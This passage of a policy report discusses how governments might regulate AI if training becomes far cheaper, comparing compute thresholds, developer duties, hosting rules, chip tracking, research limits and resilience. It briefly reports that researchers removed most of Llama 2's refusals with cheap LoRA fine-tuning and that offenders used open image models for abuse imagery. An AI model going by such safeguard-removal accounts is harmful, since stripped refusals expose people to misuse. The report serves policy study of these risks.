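Neither proposal gives much detail on developers who don't join. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) notes that Pachocki's version doesn't specify the safety milestone or who would verify it. Each lab also measures loss on its own text and in its own units, so a shared limit would need a common test. UA.News reports that even a slowdown agreed among willing companies could count as illegal collusion between competitors, and that OpenAI has asked lawmakers whether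 the law allows it.

### Duties on large developers

Another approach is to regulate the company instead of the model. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued in 2025 for rules that would apply to developers based on their size and spending on AI research, regardless of how much computation a particular model took to train. A company with billions of dollars to spend on experiments would stay covered even if its best model took very little computation to train.

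According to ITHome, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that a training-compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP can miss capable models, and that relying on it had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, outside the rules. Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 FLOP for large developers. It expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most developers because it believes it trains models more efficiently than its rivals.

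*How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) proposes a broader option, capping all the computation an AI company spends on making models more capable. It treats work that needs little computation as negligible, which is reasonable today. But if a frontier model could be trained with a thousandth of the present computation, the work it leaves out could include training one.

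Company-level duties don't cover small developers. They are still worth having if small developers lag behind large ones by a year or more, because dangerous abilities would then appear first in the models of companies that must test for them and report what they find.

### Hosting, sale and use

Governments could also act after training, when someone offers a model to others. They could require hosting sites to check models before offering them for download, make companies that sell AI services responsible for safeguards, and punish harmful uses directly. Janet Egan and Lennart Heim argued in 2023 that cloud companies should check who their largest customers are, much as banks do. The November export rule already pushes data centres to answer questions about their customers.

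Hosting rules can cover a cheap model as well as an expensive one if it runs on somebody else's computers, but people can run capable models at home. Clark describes Prima.cpp, a program that splits a language model across ordinary devices. Its developers ran models with 70 billion parameters on two laptops, a desktop and a phone. The rules would still stop casual misuse and limit how many people a harmful service could reach, but they wouldn't stop a determined person with a copy of the weights.

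### Tracking new kinds of chip

If cheap training depended on a new kind of chip, governments could try to track those chips. Manufacturers might have to register each sale, and owners might have to report where their chips are. In 2023 Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips should occasionally save a record of the weights they are training, so that inspectors could check a developer's account of a training run.

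Analogue hardware would make both steps harder. The usual performance measures are poorly suited to analogue arrays, and a register of all chips that can change their own weights could also cover harmless sensors that learn to correct their own errors. An inspector would learn little from saved weights if they worked in only one device.

Timing matters more than any of these details, because registering chips is fairly easy while only one or two factories make them and nearly impossible once millions are in phones and cameras. Tracking chips also doesn't address the possibility of a better training algorithm that runs on GPUs people already own.

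### Restricting efficiency research

One option is to restrict research on making training more efficient. In 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that considers advanced AI extremely dangerous, published a draft treaty that would restrict this research as well as limit training computation. Their reasoning is that if algorithms keep improving, developers can train better models every year within a fixed limit on computation.

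Companies already keep some of this research secret. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic let METR study how fast its research was speeding up, but removed details of the causes from the published report. McCandlish cited commercial sensitivity and the risk of handing others "a roadmap".

A proposal called Plan A would make all advances in training algorithms public and rely on monitoring every computing cluster large enough to use them. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, argues that Anthropic's low training figures are very bad news for this plan, because smaller clusters that nobody monitors may soon be large enough. In a reply, Vladimir_Nesov points out that Anthropic's statement covers most, but not all, of its 2026 models. Nesov estimates that matching one of the strongest would still take about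 10^26 FLOP, even with this year's better methods.

A ban on efficiency research would be very hard to enforce because people can do useful work cheaply in their spare time, as the GPT-2 speedrun shows. Byrnes expects the decisive work to come from researchers who experiment with toy models and publish the results. Inspectors looking for large clusters would not find these researchers. The ban would also restrict work on cheaper phones, medical devices and lower electricity use. Voluntary secrecy is more practical and might delay the spread of a method by months or years, but it leaves the advantage with the companies that already lead.

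### Preparing for misuse

If governments can't control who has capable models, they can try to limit the harm. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and want to make it central. RAND (2026) defines resilience as the ability to withstand shocks, adapt and recover.

The essay *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* describes how a paper by Bernardi and colleagues divides ways of reducing harm from AI into avoidance, defence and remedy. If someone wants to use AI to attack a power grid, avoidance makes it harder to use a model for the attack, for example through refusals. Defence makes the attack less likely to succeed, for example by fixing the grid's software. Remedy limits the damage afterwards, for example by making sure a city can restart its own electricity supply. Only avoidance depends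 on controlling the model, so defence and remedy are just as useful if capable models become cheap to train.

The same holds for some controls on physical materials. A company that makes DNA to order can refuse to make parts of a dangerous virus, no matter who designed them or what help the designer had.

Kapoor and colleagues expect AI to change society only as fast as people and organisations can adapt. This is reassuring about some risks, but it also means that defences will be adopted slowly. A hospital may take years to replace its old computers, while a criminal can start using a new model on the day it comes out. Resilience also works poorly where a single successful attack would be catastrophic, as with an engineered pandemic. It is still the safest option on this list, because most of it would be useful even if training never got much cheaper.

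### Wide access as a safeguard, and the misuse it allows

Cheap training would also give more people access to AI, which many want for good reasons. Researchers outside the big companies could train their own models and change one thing at a time to see what causes a fault. Fewer people would depend on what a handful of companies decide. Westover and Sheffield value outside access because it spreads both power and information about what models can do.

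Cheap training also lets outsiders check claims. SOTAAZ Lab could repeat Q Labs' experiments with Dust because the runs were small. Nobody outside Anthropic can check METR's report on the company in the same way, because METR depended on Anthropic for its data and readers can't see the parts Anthropic removed.

There is also evidence of misuse. In 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, reported that offenders were using freely available image models to make sexual abuse images of children on their own computers, where no company could stop them. In the same year, Simon Lermen and colleagues removed most refusals from Meta's largest Llama 2 chat model using LoRA, a fine-tuning method, on one GPU for less than $200. These cases show that safeguards built into a model don't last once people can retrain it, and that some people will take advantage of this, but they don't show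 that open models have helped anyone to kill on a large scale.

Clark summarises a more general worry of the researcher Michael Nielsen, that even well-behaved AI would make dangerous technologies easier to create. The risk then depends heavily on how many people have access. If one person in 100,000 would use a capable model for a serious attack, a hundred people with access would probably include no attackers, while a million would include about ten. More access also means more defenders, but an attacker needs to find only one target that they have failed to protect.

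There is therefore a strong case for wide access to models whose worst uses society can cope with, but a weak one for models that could help someone cause a pandemic. Researchers can also get much of the benefit from models a year or two behind the frontier, though this compromise is possible only while such a gap exists.

### If training becomes 10, 1,000 or 1,000,000 times cheaper

The following is analysis, not a result from the literature. It starts from a training run of 10^26 FLOP, which costs about $85 million at the rental price used earlier, and assumes that all the savings come from better algorithms on ordinary GPUs.

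| | 10 times cheaper | 1,000 times cheaper | 1,000,000 times cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the run | $8.5 million | $85,000 | $85 |
| Computation (FLOP) | 10^25 | 10^23 | 10^20 |
| H100s needed to finish in a month | 8,000 | 80 | 1, in 57 hours |

The next table gives a rough judgement of how each option would hold up.

| Option | 10 times | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
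| Compute thresholds | Work if lowered | Cover too many developers to enforce | Fail |
| Capability triggers | Work | Work for models that regulators know about | Work mainly for public services |
| Loss limits | Work among willing labs | Don't bind most developers | Useful only as a measurement |
| Duties on large developers | Work | Give early warning | Give early warning if large labs still lead |
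| Hosting and sale controls | Work | Reduce casual misuse | Limit large-scale services |
| Chip tracking | Works | Misses most small clusters | Fails |
| Limits on efficiency research | Might cause delay | Too late for methods already known | Too late for methods already known |
| Resilience | Helps | Essential | The main defence left |

If the saving came from cheaper hardware instead, the run would still take 10^26 operations. A compute threshold would still formally apply, unless the operations were analogue, but officials would have the same trouble finding the developers. Chip tracking would be more useful in this case, if it began before the new chips were common.

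The middle column matters most for policy. Eighty H100s are about a tenth of what a Chinese company can rent in one data centre without a licence under the November export rule. Many universities and small companies could also afford the run.

In the last column, running a model would cost more than training it. Generating a billion tokens with a trillion-parameter model takes about 2 × 10^21 FLOP, or at least $1,700 of GPU time, 20 times the price of the training run. Unless running models also became much cheaper, anyone using one on a large scale would still need a lot of hardware. Governments could then monitor the data centres that run models, even if they could no longer tell who was training them.
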